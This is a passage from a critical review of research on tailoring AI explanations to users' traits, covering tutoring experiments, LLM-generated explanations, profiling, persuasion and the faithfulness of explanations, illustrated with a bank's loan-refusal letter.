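| Conscientiousness | Low scorers learned more with explanations than without; high scorers learned less |
| Reading proficiency | Strong readers found the hints less confusing with explanations; weak readers found them more confusing |

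The first result shows prediction, not moderation, because it concerns only students who had explanations. The prediction was strong, with need for cognition accounting for about 28 per cent of the variation in attention, which ranged from less than a second to 140 seconds per hint. The other two results do show moderation. In both, the effect of explanations changed direction depending on the trait, which is the pattern that personalisation needs. Conati and colleagues suggest that the program could strongly encourage less conscientious students to use explanations and perhaps withhold them from the others.

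That would be premature. Splitting the 41 students at the middle of a trait's scores leaves only eight to twelve people in each of the four groups. The estimated difference between high and low scorers' gains has a margin of error of about ±1.2 standard deviations. Only a very large difference could reach statistical significance in such a small sample, and any estimate that does is probably too large.

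Testing many traits also makes false findings more likely. A trait that makes no difference will still produce a significant result in 5 per cent of tests, so eleven independent tests of such traits have a 43 per cent chance of producing at least one false finding. Conati and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they measured but not for the number of traits. If they had corrected for both with the strictest common method, none of the three results would have been significant.

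They also left out the six students who never opened an explanation, some of whom said the hints needed no explaining. The comparison group presumably contained students like that too, but nobody could identify and remove them. So the two groups may have differed in ways other than the explanations.

The result for reading is still plausible, since the explanations contained a lot of text. The result for conscientiousness is harder to account for. Conati and colleagues suggest that conscientious students follow hints even without an explanation, while other students need a reason to. This would explain why explanations didn't help conscientious students, but not why those students learned less with them. Conati later took part in a more direct test, a tutoring experiment that personalised the explanations.

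### Need for cognition

Researchers on explanations have studied need for cognition more than any other trait. Psychologists have found in many settings that high scorers seek out more information and think it through, while low scorers rely more on cues such as the fame of the source.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in photographed meals by swapping one ingredient for another. A simulated AI, right 75 per cent of the time, made suggestions. Some people saw the suggestion and its explanation at once. Others used designs that pushed them to think first, for example by making them wait for the suggestion. These are the shares of correct answers when the AI was wrong:

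| Task | High scorers, explanation at once | High scorers, made to think first | Low scorers, explanation at once | Low scorers, made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose both ingredients | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Choose the ingredient to remove | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |

The results do not establish that the trait changed how much people gained from being made to think first. Over the whole task, high scorers gained 9 points and low scorers gained 3. Only the high scorers' gain was significant, but the difference between the two gains could be due to chance, and in the first half of the task the groups gained almost equally. Neither group did worse when made to think first. The trait clearly predicted performance, however. High scorers who saw explanations at once got 44 per cent of all meals completely right, compared with 25 per cent for low scorers.

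Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, gave people an explanation with no recommendation. Participants in a nutrition quiz read explanations such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and had to work out the answer themselves. In a later test, high scorers had made 39 per cent of the possible improvement and low scorers 26 per cent. The groups did not differ significantly when they got no help from the AI.

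This is probably the best evidence that need for cognition moderates the effect of an explanation, although finding a significant difference in one condition and not in another is not a test of moderation. It doesn't support giving low scorers something other than the explanations. In the first run of the experiment, people who learned only whether their answers were right improved by 14 per cent, so low scorers seem to have benefited from the explanations too, though less than high scorers. The design would help everybody but widen the gap between high and low scorers.

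An experiment on music recommendations by Millecamp and others in 2019 had the opposite result. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports that explanations made people with low need for cognition more confident in the playlists they had put together and made those with high need for cognition less confident. The reversal was in confidence, and the playlists may have been no better or worse. The same team did not find this reversal again in 2020, when openness and musical expertise seemed to matter instead. The meal study and the 2019 music study would suggest opposite rules for matching explanations to need for cognition.

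Cau and Spano's own experiment, published in *User Modeling and User-Adapted Interaction*, used a task much like the loan officer's. They asked 288 people, most of whom knew little about lending, to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no AI. Another saw a small model's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information, each with a different type of explanation: similar cases, SHAP contributions, a rule or counterfactuals.

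Among the 192 people who saw explanations, those with high and low need for cognition made about equally accurate decisions and found the task about equally hard. A gap in accuracy of more than about five percentage points is unlikely. Both groups said the applicant's details mattered most to their decisions, followed by the explanation and then the information about the AI's prediction. Cau and Spano had expected people with low need for cognition to rank the prediction above the explanation. *New UMUAI Paper*, an announcement from their research group, CG3HCI, concludes that personality "may play a smaller role than expected" in complex decisions.

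This is good evidence that need for cognition doesn't predict performance on such a task. It is weaker evidence about whether need for cognition changes how well each type of explanation works, because the comparison combined all four types. If people high in need for cognition had done better with counterfactuals and people low in it had done better with SHAP, the two groups could still have performed equally overall. Only about 48 people read each type, too few to test this usefully.

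Cau and Spano suggest that a difficult task may hide differences between people. That seems likely here, because participants got only about half of their decisions right, and enjoying thinking doesn't help much when people have to guess. Cau and Spano mention a 2023 maze experiment that did test, on a hard task, whether need for cognition changed the effect of explanations on over-reliance. It found no sign of this, perhaps for the same reason.

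### Thinking style and experience

*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) used puzzles instead of a questionnaire to measure how people think. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. People who resist the tempting answer have what the researchers call a deliberative style.

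In two studies, with 216 and 960 participants in the United States, people chose between pairs of explanations for a loan decision or an online advert. Deliberative people had a stronger preference for specific facts over broad categories in the loan explanations, but being deliberative made no detectable difference for adverts.

This does not give the bank a reason to send different letters. In the first study, the average preference for specific facts had a strength of 0.34, and it rose by about 0.20 with each standard deviation of deliberativeness. Someone one standard deviation less deliberative than average would therefore still have preferred the specific facts, at 0.14. The kind of decision, however, did reverse the preference. For adverts, people would rather read that they had visited "sports websites" than see the name of a particular basketball site.

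People also preferred six reasons to three in both settings, and in the first study this preference did not depend on their thinking style. These results therefore give little support for sending the longer letter only to deliberative applicants. However, the participants chose for an imaginary customer, and Ramon and colleagues did not test which explanations the participants understood.

Designers might also tailor explanations to users' experience. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts produced by SHAP, LIME and similar methods, with and without a written explanation by a large language model. Every participant rated charts both ways, so the researchers could test directly whether a trait changed the text's effect. On average, the text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales.

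People who often used explanation tools gained less from the text, while people who often used AI in daily life gained more trust from it. A system that sorted users into "experienced" and "inexperienced" would therefore group together people whom the text affected differently. Frequent users of explanation tools had also given higher ratings overall, so their ratings had less room to rise. By these estimates, someone two steps above average on the tool-use scale would gain almost no perceived understanding from the text, but wouldn't lose any. The simplest policy is to show everyone the text, assuming that it improves actual understanding, which Truss and colleagues did not measure.

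### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. Nimmo and colleagues, and Cau and Spano, mostly tested whether traits predict outcomes, and found little. The studies that found moderation tested whether traits change the effect of an explanation, so both sets of results can be true.

The remaining differences may depend on how much the reader has to do. Need for cognition mattered when students and music listeners had to open the explanations themselves, and when people in the nutrition quiz had to turn a fact into an answer. It made no detectable difference in the second music experiment or in Cau and Spano's, where the explanations were always on the screen. Perhaps the trait affects whether people bother with an explanation more than what they get out of it. If so, the bank could help low scorers more by putting the most useful sentence at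 the top of the letter than by writing them a different letter. But this pattern comes from a few studies that also differed in many other ways.

The length of an explanation probably matters too. Six pages about a tutoring program's rules demand much more of a reader than ten highlighted words do, so a result from one kind of explanation may not hold for the other.

Poor measurement could hide real differences in how explanations work for people with different traits. According to the *Survey on Individual Differences in Visualization* (2020), psychologists first measured need for cognition with 34 questions and later with 18. Cau and Spano used six, and Gajos and Mamykina used four. Short questionnaires measure a trait less precisely, which makes its effects look smaller. Several teams then split people into two groups at or near the middle score and compared the groups. This puts people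 with nearly identical scores into opposite groups, and if scores follow a bell curve, it loses about as much information as discarding a third of the participants. Cau and Spano criticise the practice themselves.

Researchers may also be measuring the wrong things. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), need for cognition did not predict how often people used AI for a task, but their general attitude to AI did. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that in earlier studies, people's general tendency to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI advice. Both findings are again about what predicts behaviour, but they suggest that broad personality traits are often too far removed from the task to be very useful.

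Of the traits in the study, reading proficiency has the most obvious reason to matter, because someone who struggles with long texts will struggle with a long explanation. Conati and colleagues propose giving weak readers less text and more graphics. If strong readers understood that version just as well, the program could show it to everyone without testing their reading first.

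## Tests of tailored explanations, and the risks of tailoring

Even if some applicants learn more from a table and others from a sentence, the bank still has to tell them apart, and its tailored letters have to work better than one good letter. This is the third premise of the argument for tailoring. The fourth is that tailoring helps people understand more and rely on the AI more appropriately, without treating anyone unfairly. Researchers have tested these premises much less often than they have measured traits. According to *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024), only two earlier works had both designed and tested personalised explanations of an AI's behaviour, though there are older experiments on film recommendations.

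### How a system tailors an explanation

Tailoring software collects information about the user, such as a job title, a questionnaire score or a record of what the user has done, and keeps a summary of it, called a user model. It then applies a rule to this summary to choose how to change the explanation's content, detail, form or timing. In *XAI to Increase the Effectiveness of an Intelligent Pedagogical Agent*, Hostetter, Conati and colleagues (2023) built a system that does all this while a student works.

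Their tutor teaches probability through twelve problems. Before most of them, the student chooses to solve the problem alone, solve it with the tutor or read a worked solution. At certain points the tutor suggests a different choice and explains why. It also extracts 142 facts from the record of the student's work, such as the average time per step and the number of hints requested.

To build the user model, the researchers used the records of 127 students to infer what each seemed to want from the choices they made. They found three attitudes. Some students tried to learn as much as possible, some tried to learn efficiently, and some spent little time and learned little. A neural network then predicts a new student's attitude before each problem. The rule lists sentences for different combinations of the student's choice, the tutor's suggestion and the predicted attitude. For example, if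 a student asks for a worked solution but the tutor thinks they should solve the problem alone, a student who wants to learn as much as possible reads that this is a good exercise for applying what they know, while one who wants to learn efficiently reads that the problem is at the right level and that solving it will make their learning more efficient.

Each step can fail. The information may be misleading, since a student who leaves the program open over lunch looks slow. It may also be scarce, since the bank may deal with Nadia only once. The user model may be wrong. After one problem, the network predicted the student's attitude correctly 67 per cent of the time, so Hostetter and colleagues waited until the third problem, when accuracy reached 79 per cent. Even then, about one student in five would have got a sentence meant for someone with a different attitude. A prediction counted as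 correct if it agreed with an attitude inferred from the student's behaviour, and nobody asked the students what they wanted.

The rule may be wrong even if the user model is right. Hostetter and colleagues based theirs on general research on learning and explanation, and no experiment had shown that efficiency-minded students learn more from a sentence about efficiency. Finally, the text may not come out as intended. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) describes a language model that varies the tone, detail and format of its explanations for different user profiles. In one case study, people who tried to match explanations to the profiles did better than chance, but were right only 49.8 per cent of the time.

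These errors compound. Suppose the bank's questionnaire sorts 80 of every 100 applicants correctly, and the version assigned to each type suits 80 per cent of the people in it. Then 68 applicants get the version that suits them, 64 because both steps worked and 4 because two mistakes cancelled out. In the earlier example of the table and the sentence, the bank had to give more than two-thirds of applicants the version that suited them to do better than sending everyone the table.

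A disappointing result therefore doesn't show which step went wrong. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff (2012) use a method that tests the steps separately. They asked participants directly for their favourite actors and preferred genres, so that a wrong guess about a person could not distort the test of the explanation text.

### A tutor for students who skip explanations

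Bahel and colleagues started from Conati's earlier study of a different tutoring program. In that study, students low in need for cognition paid less attention to explanations, and students low in conscientiousness seemed to learn more with them. Bahel and colleagues reasoned that students low in both traits would benefit from the explanations but would not open them.

In the original program, students have to click a button to open the six pages that explain a hint. In the personalised version, the first page opens by itself next to the hint. If the student tries to close the explanation within 27 seconds, a box describes the value of reading it and asks whether they are sure. That was the median time that students high in need for cognition had spent on the explanations in the earlier study. The six pages are the same in both versions, so Bahel and colleagues personalised only the timing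 and the prompting.

They recruited 39 students at their university, who all scored below the earlier study's median on both traits. Twenty-three used the personalised version and 16 the original. The students read a textbook chapter about an algorithm, took a test, solved three problems with the program and then took a similar test, while an eye tracker recorded what they looked at. Three students in the personalised group never received a hint, which left 20 in that group.

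| Result | Personalised version | Original version |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the first page | All 20 (it opened by itself) | 7 of 16 |
| Went on to further pages | 14 of 20 | 3 of 16 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 34.1 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Average share of the possible improvement in marks | 70% | 20% |

The change clearly made students use the explanations more. Most of the increase seems to have come from opening the page automatically, since seven of the ten students who saw the warning box dismissed it. Four of those seven had already spent more than 27 seconds on the explanations at an earlier hint, so they had less reason to stay. Students looked at the first page for roughly 5 to 40 seconds on its first few appearances, but for 5 seconds or less on later ones.

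Students with the personalised version also agreed more strongly that they understood the hints in general. They tended to find the explanations more confusing and distracting than did the seven students who had chosen to open them, though the differences were not significant. When Bahel and colleagues asked six dissatisfied students why they were dissatisfied, two said the explanations were too wordy, two thought the hint itself was unimportant, and two said the windows appeared too often.

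The effect on learning is so large that it is hard to believe. The standardised mean difference is 2.88, which means that a randomly chosen student from the personalised group would learn more than one from the other group about 98 per cent of the time. Yet the six pages explain why the tutor gave a hint and how it calculated the student's score, not the algorithm that the test covered. Perhaps students who knew the reason for a hint took it more seriously, but that would have to make an enormous difference to account for this result.

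Part of the gap comes from the comparison group's poor results. Its students could open explanations and made 20 per cent of the possible improvement, whereas students in Conati's earlier study who got hints without any explanations made 45 per cent. Low scores on both traits may account for some of that difference, and so may chance in a group of 16.

Bahel and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.5 between attention to the explanations and learning, but they calculated it across both groups together. One group was higher on both measures, so a correlation would appear even if reading more made no difference within either group. The two students in the original group who spent by far the longest on the later pages learned very little.

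Even if the learning effect is real, it does not show that the program should treat students differently, because every participant was low in both traits. Students high in both traits might also do better when the first page opens by itself, in which case the program could open it for everyone and skip the personality test. However, Conati's small earlier study gave weak evidence that conscientious students might do worse. The experiment excluded about 70 per cent of potential participants because they were not low in both traits, so it does not show what would suit most students. To find out, researchers would have to test both ways of delivering the explanation on both kinds of student.

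### Fitted versions against common ones

Hostetter and colleagues ran a larger experiment, but they compared personalised explanations with no explanations, which is an easier test. They randomly assigned 180 computer science students to a tutor that gave suggestions with personalised explanations, suggestions alone or no suggestions. The final analysis covered 144 of them. On questions that matched the first test, the average mark rose from 0.73 to 0.81 out of 1 with personalised explanations, from 0.77 to 0.79 with suggestions alone and from 0.75 to 0.76 with no suggestions. Only the group given personalised explanations improved significantly, and it did not spend significantly longer on the problems.

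This is evidence that the explanations helped, but it doesn't show whether tailoring them made a difference. The tutor already had a version that gave every student the same short reason, such as that solving the problem alone would improve learning. The experiment would have tested personalisation if one group had received that version. Hostetter and colleagues also checked whether personality changed the effect. The explanations helped some students, such as those low in neuroticism, more than others, but did not seem to harm any group. The researchers therefore suggest giving them to everyone, subject to a larger study.

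*Not all users are the same* (2021) tested a robot that had to explain its actions in a disaster-rescue task to people of five types. One version fitted the explanation to the person's type, and the other gave everyone a compromise that the software had calculated to work as well as possible across all five. The fitted version did better on every measure. However, the researchers told each participant which type to be, so the robot could not misjudge anyone's type. Only 20 participants tested each version, four of each type.

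*Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, November 2026) describes a much more demanding test, which tailored only the order of the sentences to each person. First, 122 people read six facts about each of four offers, such as a mobile-phone plan and a cleaning service, and wrote down how they understood the offer. Software estimated which kinds of fact each person mentioned, how prominently, and which ones they mentioned together. It then chose an order for that person, usually starting with the kind of fact most prominent in their writing.

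Some days or weeks later, the same people read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each had six short sentences on topics such as price, directions and availability. One recommendation used the sentence order calculated for the reader, another used the order calculated for a different participant, and a third used an order based on the average of everyone else. For the remaining one, a language model chose the order after receiving the reader's profile and the sentences. People could read for as long as they liked. The text then disappeared, and they answered one question about a single detail and another that required combining at least two pieces of information.

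| Basis for the order | Correct answers | Agreed that they had understood | Would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's own profile | 86.5% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
| Another participant's profile | 66.0% | 32.8% | 41.0% |
| Average profile | 63.9% | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| Language model with the reader's profile | 73.0% | 44.3% | 45.9% |

This experiment is the best evidence for premise 3. Orders fitted to a person's own profile were significantly better than each of the others. The experiment included both comparisons needed to support the premise, one with a common version and one with a version fitted to somebody else, and it tested what people knew instead of whether they felt they understood. The wording was identical throughout, so readable writing or extra content cannot explain the result.

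There are still reasons for caution. The average order was a common version but not necessarily a good one. It did no better than a stranger's order, and no competent editor had arranged the sentences to read well. The effect is also surprisingly large for reordering the sentences in a text of about 75 words, which people typically read for about 40 seconds. For one of the four recommendations, the language model's order did better than the reader's own (78.3 against 73.4 per cent). The sample came from lecture halls, social media and a group of doctoral students. Another team should repeat the experiment before a bank acts on it.

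The sentences also described what the AI recommended, not how it made the choice. People may have established habits for reading about prices and opening times, but not for reading about how a model weighs debts.

Tintarev and Masthoff found nearly the opposite in four older experiments on films and cameras, each with between 33 and 48 participants. Participants read a short explanation of a film or camera and rated how much they thought they would like it. They rated it again after learning more about it, by reading reviews in most of the experiments and by watching the film in the last one. A smaller change between the ratings meant that the explanation had prepared them better.

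The personalised text mentioned the feature that mattered most to the reader, such as a favourite actor, while the common text mentioned genre and another feature chosen at random. Overall, personalisation made people's first ratings less accurate, though it may have made people more satisfied with the explanations. But in *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (2008), Tintarev and Masthoff report no significant difference between personalised and other explanations in the first of the four experiments. There was no significant difference in the second either, but people declined to give a first rating in 15.2 per cent of cases with personalised text and only 4.3 per cent with the common text.

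The personalised text may have misled people because a favourite actor can appear in a bad film. The random feature was sometimes other viewers' average rating, which could be a better guide even for someone who cares mainly about actors. In this experiment, the software chose what to include based on what readers found important, whereas Munduku and Negre kept all the content and put the important part first. That could explain why the two results differ, although the experiments also measured different things.

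Other studies asked mainly what people liked. Bahel and colleagues describe a study by Kim and others (2024) in which patients with a speech impairment and their clinicians saw both a detailed and a less detailed explanation. Patients preferred the less detailed one, while clinicians preferred the more detailed one. Nunes and Jannach (2017), in *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support*, mention an experiment in which personalised word clouds made recommendations seem more transparent and modestly raised satisfaction. Given Tintarev and Masthoff's results, such preferences are weak evidence that people also make better decisions.

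### Text written by language models

Language models make it easy to write a different explanation for every reader, but most tests so far have given everyone the same text. Truss and colleagues, for example, gave all participants the same written explanations of standard charts. Their prompt told the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write for non-technical users, engineers and decision-makers all at once. The explanations raised perceived understanding and trust, especially among people who seldom used explanation tools, and perceived understanding rose for all seven charts.

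People agreed more strongly with the statements "I understand how the model works" and, in effect, "I trust this prediction". Truss and colleagues acknowledge that logical-sounding text can produce an illusion of understanding. Two details strengthen this concern. First, people spent only about 5 per cent longer on pages that had an extra six-part text to read, a difference that could be due to chance. Some may have skimmed the text, though it may also have saved them time puzzling over the chart. Second, the largest gains in both understanding and trust were for a heat map of a faulty circuit board, whose text ended by reporting that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. A reader could reasonably trust the system more after that sentence without understanding the map any better.

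Experience may also be a poor basis for tailoring here. About 59 per cent of these online participants said they used explanation tools at least weekly, which is implausibly high for specialised software. Many may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots.

Experiments that test learning are less encouraging. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people who were given a language model's explanations of a problem-solving strategy did no better than people who worked the strategy out themselves, even though language-model judges had rated those explanations highly. Short explanations by human experts did help people who started out stronger. These were exploratory comparisons of subgroups, but the suggested reason is plausible: the generated text was well structured and wordy, and the judges did not mark it down for being complicated. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation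 Evaluation* (2026) cites a similar warning that language models tend to give so much detail that they can overwhelm users.

A few teams have varied the text of explanations. In *Mind the Prompt*, people reported understanding a computer-generated plan better after the model adapted its first explanation to them. But by then they had read two explanations of the same plan, and a second explanation that wasn't adapted to them might have helped as much. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* also describes an experiment by Okoso and others with six tones, such as humorous and formal, in which the effect of the tone depended on the topic and the user. This gives some support to premise 2, but a designer would still need to know which tone to use for whom.

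*Less or More* (2025) tested when to show explanations. Forty-four people received recommendations from a language model on a very small screen. In one version, a structured explanation was always visible. In another, whether it appeared depended on the system's confidence in the recommendation, not on the reader. This adaptive version did less to raise trust and satisfaction, which could be a fault or a benefit.

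In the experiment by Munduku and Negre, the language model, Mistral 7B, did worse than a fixed rule, although both had the reader's profile and only the model also had the new sentences. Mistral 7B is a small model from 2023, so current models might do better. The result shows that a detailed profile is not enough, because the system must also be able to use it.

### Layers and user control

A system can let readers choose the explanation they need instead of guessing for them. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation User Interfaces*, distinguish adaptive systems, which change their behaviour automatically, from interactive ones, which let people explore, ask follow-up questions and open more detail. A layered explanation is the simplest interactive kind. It needs no questionnaire or user model, and it gives everyone access to the same information.

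The weakness of a layered explanation is that people may never open the layers. In the original version of the tutor in Bahel and colleagues' experiment, students had to click a button to see the layered explanation, and nine of the 16 never did. Three of them had not noticed the button, four saw no need for an explanation, and two wanted to concentrate on the problem. But when the first page opened automatically, 14 of 20 similar students chose to go further. The experiment is good evidence for layered designs that show everybody the top layer without their having to ask. For Nadia's letter, this would mean stating the main reason and the most useful change in the first two sentences, with a visible link to the rest.

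The two students who wanted to concentrate had a good reason to leave the explanation closed. A tutor could respect this by opening the first page once or twice and then letting the student decide whether to open it again, much as Bahel and colleagues suggest for students whose attention is declining. This would be a kind of tailoring based on what the student is doing now rather than on a personality score.

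Conversation gives users more control. Truss and colleagues note that systems that answer questions about a model have improved people's performance on tasks as well as their opinions, though users still have to know what to ask. Chari (2024), in *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, presents MetaExplainer, which works out what type of explanation a question calls for, uses a suitable method to produce it and puts the result into words. A customer and a loan officer get different explanations because they ask different questions, but the loan officer can get the customer's explanation by asking the same question. Chari's test of the first stage, on 53 questions, measured how well the software recognised questions, but not whether the people asking them understood the answers.

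The bank could also ask Nadia what matters most to her. Munduku and Negre tried this in an earlier experiment, starting with the facts that people said were important, and found that the effect depended on how much time people had to read. Their 2026 experiment did not include orders based on stated priorities, so it is still unknown whether four pieces of writing and an automated analysis work better than one direct question. The direct question would take much less time and effort. Of the 135 volunteers who began the writing tasks, 13 did not finish, and refused applicants would probably have less patience.

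### Profiling and privacy

Applicants who fill in a questionnaire can at least see that the bank is collecting extra information about them, but newer methods of profiling are harder to notice. Hostetter and colleagues inferred students' attitudes from their clicks, and Bahel and colleagues hope to detect personality traits from mouse actions and eye movements while people work. This would spare students the questionnaire but also remove their chance to refuse it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) examines hidden adaptation, in which a language model adjusts its persuasion to a person's physiological signals.

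A defender of personalisation can reply that the program needs the information only to choose a wording and could delete it afterwards. Pyrenees, Hostetter's tutor, also uses its logs for teaching, so its explanations require little extra data collection. This defence is fair for a tutor but weaker for a bank, which has little use for Nadia's need for cognition when deciding about a loan and may be tempted to keep the score for marketing.

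Another reply is to show people their profile and let them correct it. Some tutoring programs already show students current assessments of their abilities, and Hostetter and colleagues cite evidence that this can improve learning. Tintarev and Masthoff list a related aim for explanations, scrutability, meaning that users can tell the system it is wrong. Showing people their profile would reveal hidden profiling and let them catch some errors. But Nadia would have one more thing to check, and she may not know whether "low need for cognition" is accurate or what follows from it.

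Layered explanations need no user profile, so anyone who wants to build one should have to justify it. The advantage of about 20 percentage points in Munduku and Negre's experiment would probably justify a profile of reading habits if it held up, especially where people volunteered for the profile, but an expected gain in satisfaction would not.

### Unequal accounts and stereotypes

If Nadia and Omar compared their refusal letters, they could find that hers lists four factors and his lists one. Omar might reasonably feel that the bank had hidden something. The shorter letter doesn't help him if the bank made a mistake about a factor it left out, even if, as is usually argued, he understands one factor better than he would have understood four.

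Tailoring does not have to remove information, however. Munduku and Negre changed only the order of the sentences, and Bahel and colleagues changed only when the explanation appeared, so the two experiments with the largest reported benefits gave everybody the same content. A bank could make it a rule that every refused applicant gets the same facts, and that only their order, layout or timing may vary. A reader who stops after two sentences would still get a different account from one who finishes, but Omar could always read the rest.

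Tailoring can also go wrong in a less visible way, by giving users a reason that may not be why the AI made its suggestion. When Hostetter's tutor recommends a worked solution, an efficiency-minded student may read that this will keep the training on schedule. But the tutor's learned method for making suggestions was designed to increase learning, not to save time. The software chose the reason to suit the student. Worked solutions are often quicker, so the reason could still be true, but it is doubtful as an explanation of the suggestion. Students with different attitudes could see different reasons for the same suggestion.

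A related problem is that the system may put people in the wrong group, particularly when it sorts them by age, sex or nationality. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of appeals for charitable donations. Appeals tailored to the wrong demographic group consistently did worse than generic ones, while appeals tailored to the right group beat generic ones in only one of the two studies. In Munduku and Negre's experiment, by contrast, another person's sentence order did no worse than the average order. The results may differ because a message that addresses a 25-year-old as a pensioner reveals what the system assumes about the reader, while a sentence order does not.

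Tailoring to each person's own behaviour instead of their group reduces stereotyping, and Hostetter's tutor updates its prediction before every problem, so an early mistake can be corrected. But the tutor can still misclassify people. It has only three kinds of student, and someone who wants to learn thoroughly but has a deadline tonight may be put in the wrong one. A visible "show me the other version" button would let people easily switch explanations when the prediction is wrong.

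### Text that persuades without informing

Tailored arguments can influence people's choices. Tintarev and Masthoff describe a study in which people were more likely to choose a particular house when its description stressed what they cared about, such as a good location. The same technique would also make people more likely to choose a house with a serious fault, such as a leaking roof, if it had a good location.

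Experiments with language models have had mixed results. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes four studies by Matz and others (2024), with 1,788 participants, in which ChatGPT's personalised messages on subjects such as exercise and the environment were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones. *Sensed but Not Told* reports that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. It also reports that other large studies found little advantage for personalised messages over strong generic ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies have used generic messages, so the effect of tailoring remains uncertain.

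The disagreement probably depends on which generic message the personalised one is compared with, as it does for explanations. A personalised appeal easily beats a dull generic one but may not beat a good one. If so, tailoring is not the main danger, because a bank could write a single, highly persuasive refusal letter without knowing anything about Nadia, and banning profiles would not prevent that. Still, even a small extra effect from tailoring could matter when a company sends a million letters.

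People's opinions of a message are also an unreliable sign of its effect. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments on chatbot conversations about giving to charity. Changing the chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality altered trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations. A tailored explanation could likewise make Nadia feel better about the bank without affecting whether she appeals, or affect whether she appeals without her noticing any difference in the letter.

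Explanations can be tailored without becoming more persuasive. When Munduku and Negre used the reader's own order instead of the common order, correct answers rose by about 20 points, while acceptance of the recommendation was, if anything, slightly lower (39.3 against 45.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance). One would hope for this result from explanations meant to inform. But the recommendations were all for harmless outings and none was a mistake, so the study did not test whether participants would catch a bad one.

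Premise 4 requires people to accept fewer wrong outputs and more right ones, so unchanged acceptance is not enough. Tintarev and Masthoff came closest to testing this. Their films were selected at random instead of being the system's best guesses, so participants had to recognise films they would dislike as well as films they would enjoy. Personalised explanations made them worse at this. For a loan model, researchers could give officers the fitted explanation for some applications and the best common one for others, and include recommendations the researchers know are wrong. If the fitted explanations made officers accept more of the wrong recommendations, the bank should not use them, however much the officers liked them.

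## Obstacles to trustworthy AI that reviews of explainability report

An explanation can suit its reader and still be wrong about the model. Suppose a bank sends Nadia a clear letter saying it refused her application because of her debts, when the model actually rejected it because of her postcode. If she paid off her debts and applied again, the bank would still refuse her. Reviews of explainability describe this obstacle and several others, and tailoring explanations to their readers would remove only some of them.

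The reviews differ in what they examine. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) classifies the ways in which explanations go wrong. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024) examines what researchers measure when they test explanations on people. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers define, design and measure explainability. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) reviews medical systems that analyse recordings of people's voices. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counts how many papers test explanations on people at all. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly) reports on a 2025 seminar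 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the field should change direction.

| Work | Material | Method | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bove and colleagues | Recent papers on explanation methods, interfaces and tests | Literature review that produced a typology | Unfaithful, contradictory and misread explanations |
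| *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* | 73 papers with 77 user studies | Search of five databases in November 2023 | No standard measures or procedures |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 articles with user studies | Search of eight databases | Unsettled terms |
| Ebraheem and colleagues | 30 studies of voice analysis, 2015 to early 2025 | Search of six databases by one reviewer | Explanations for engineers, with little checking |
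| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers | Keyword search with a librarian | Too few tests with people |
| Stumpf and colleagues | Talks and group work by specialists | Discussion and case studies | Unclear criteria and inconsistent metrics |
| *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* | Research on explanations added after training | Argument from selected studies | 13 problems, including unfaithful explanations |

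*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* selected only papers with a user study, so it offers little evidence of how rare such studies are. Bove and colleagues list kinds of failure without estimating how often each occurs.

### Unsettled terms

Researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability", "understandability" and "transparency" interchangeably, according to Zhang and colleagues. When they distinguish the terms, their definitions can contradict one another. Ebraheem and colleagues describe one paper that uses "explainability" for a model's internal logic and "interpretability" for the intuition behind its outputs. Another paper nearly reverses this, using "interpretability" for putting the internal processes into a form people can understand and "explainability" for answering why the system behaved as it did. A bank that orders an "interpretable" model might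 therefore get a small decision tree from one supplier and a neural network with SHAP charts from another.

Loose terms can also distort reviews. For *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, the reviewers found "users" too restrictive as a search word and "evaluation" too broad, so they searched for abstracts containing words such as "trust" and "understandable". Trust in the system was the most common measure, used in 46 of the 77 studies, but the reviewers acknowledge that their search may have inflated this figure.

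*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* uses "explainable AI" only for methods that explain an opaque model by approximating it with a second model or by scoring how much each input matters. It adds that if the second model fully matched the original, the original would not be opaque and would need no explaining. By this definition, every such explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness before anyone has tested it.

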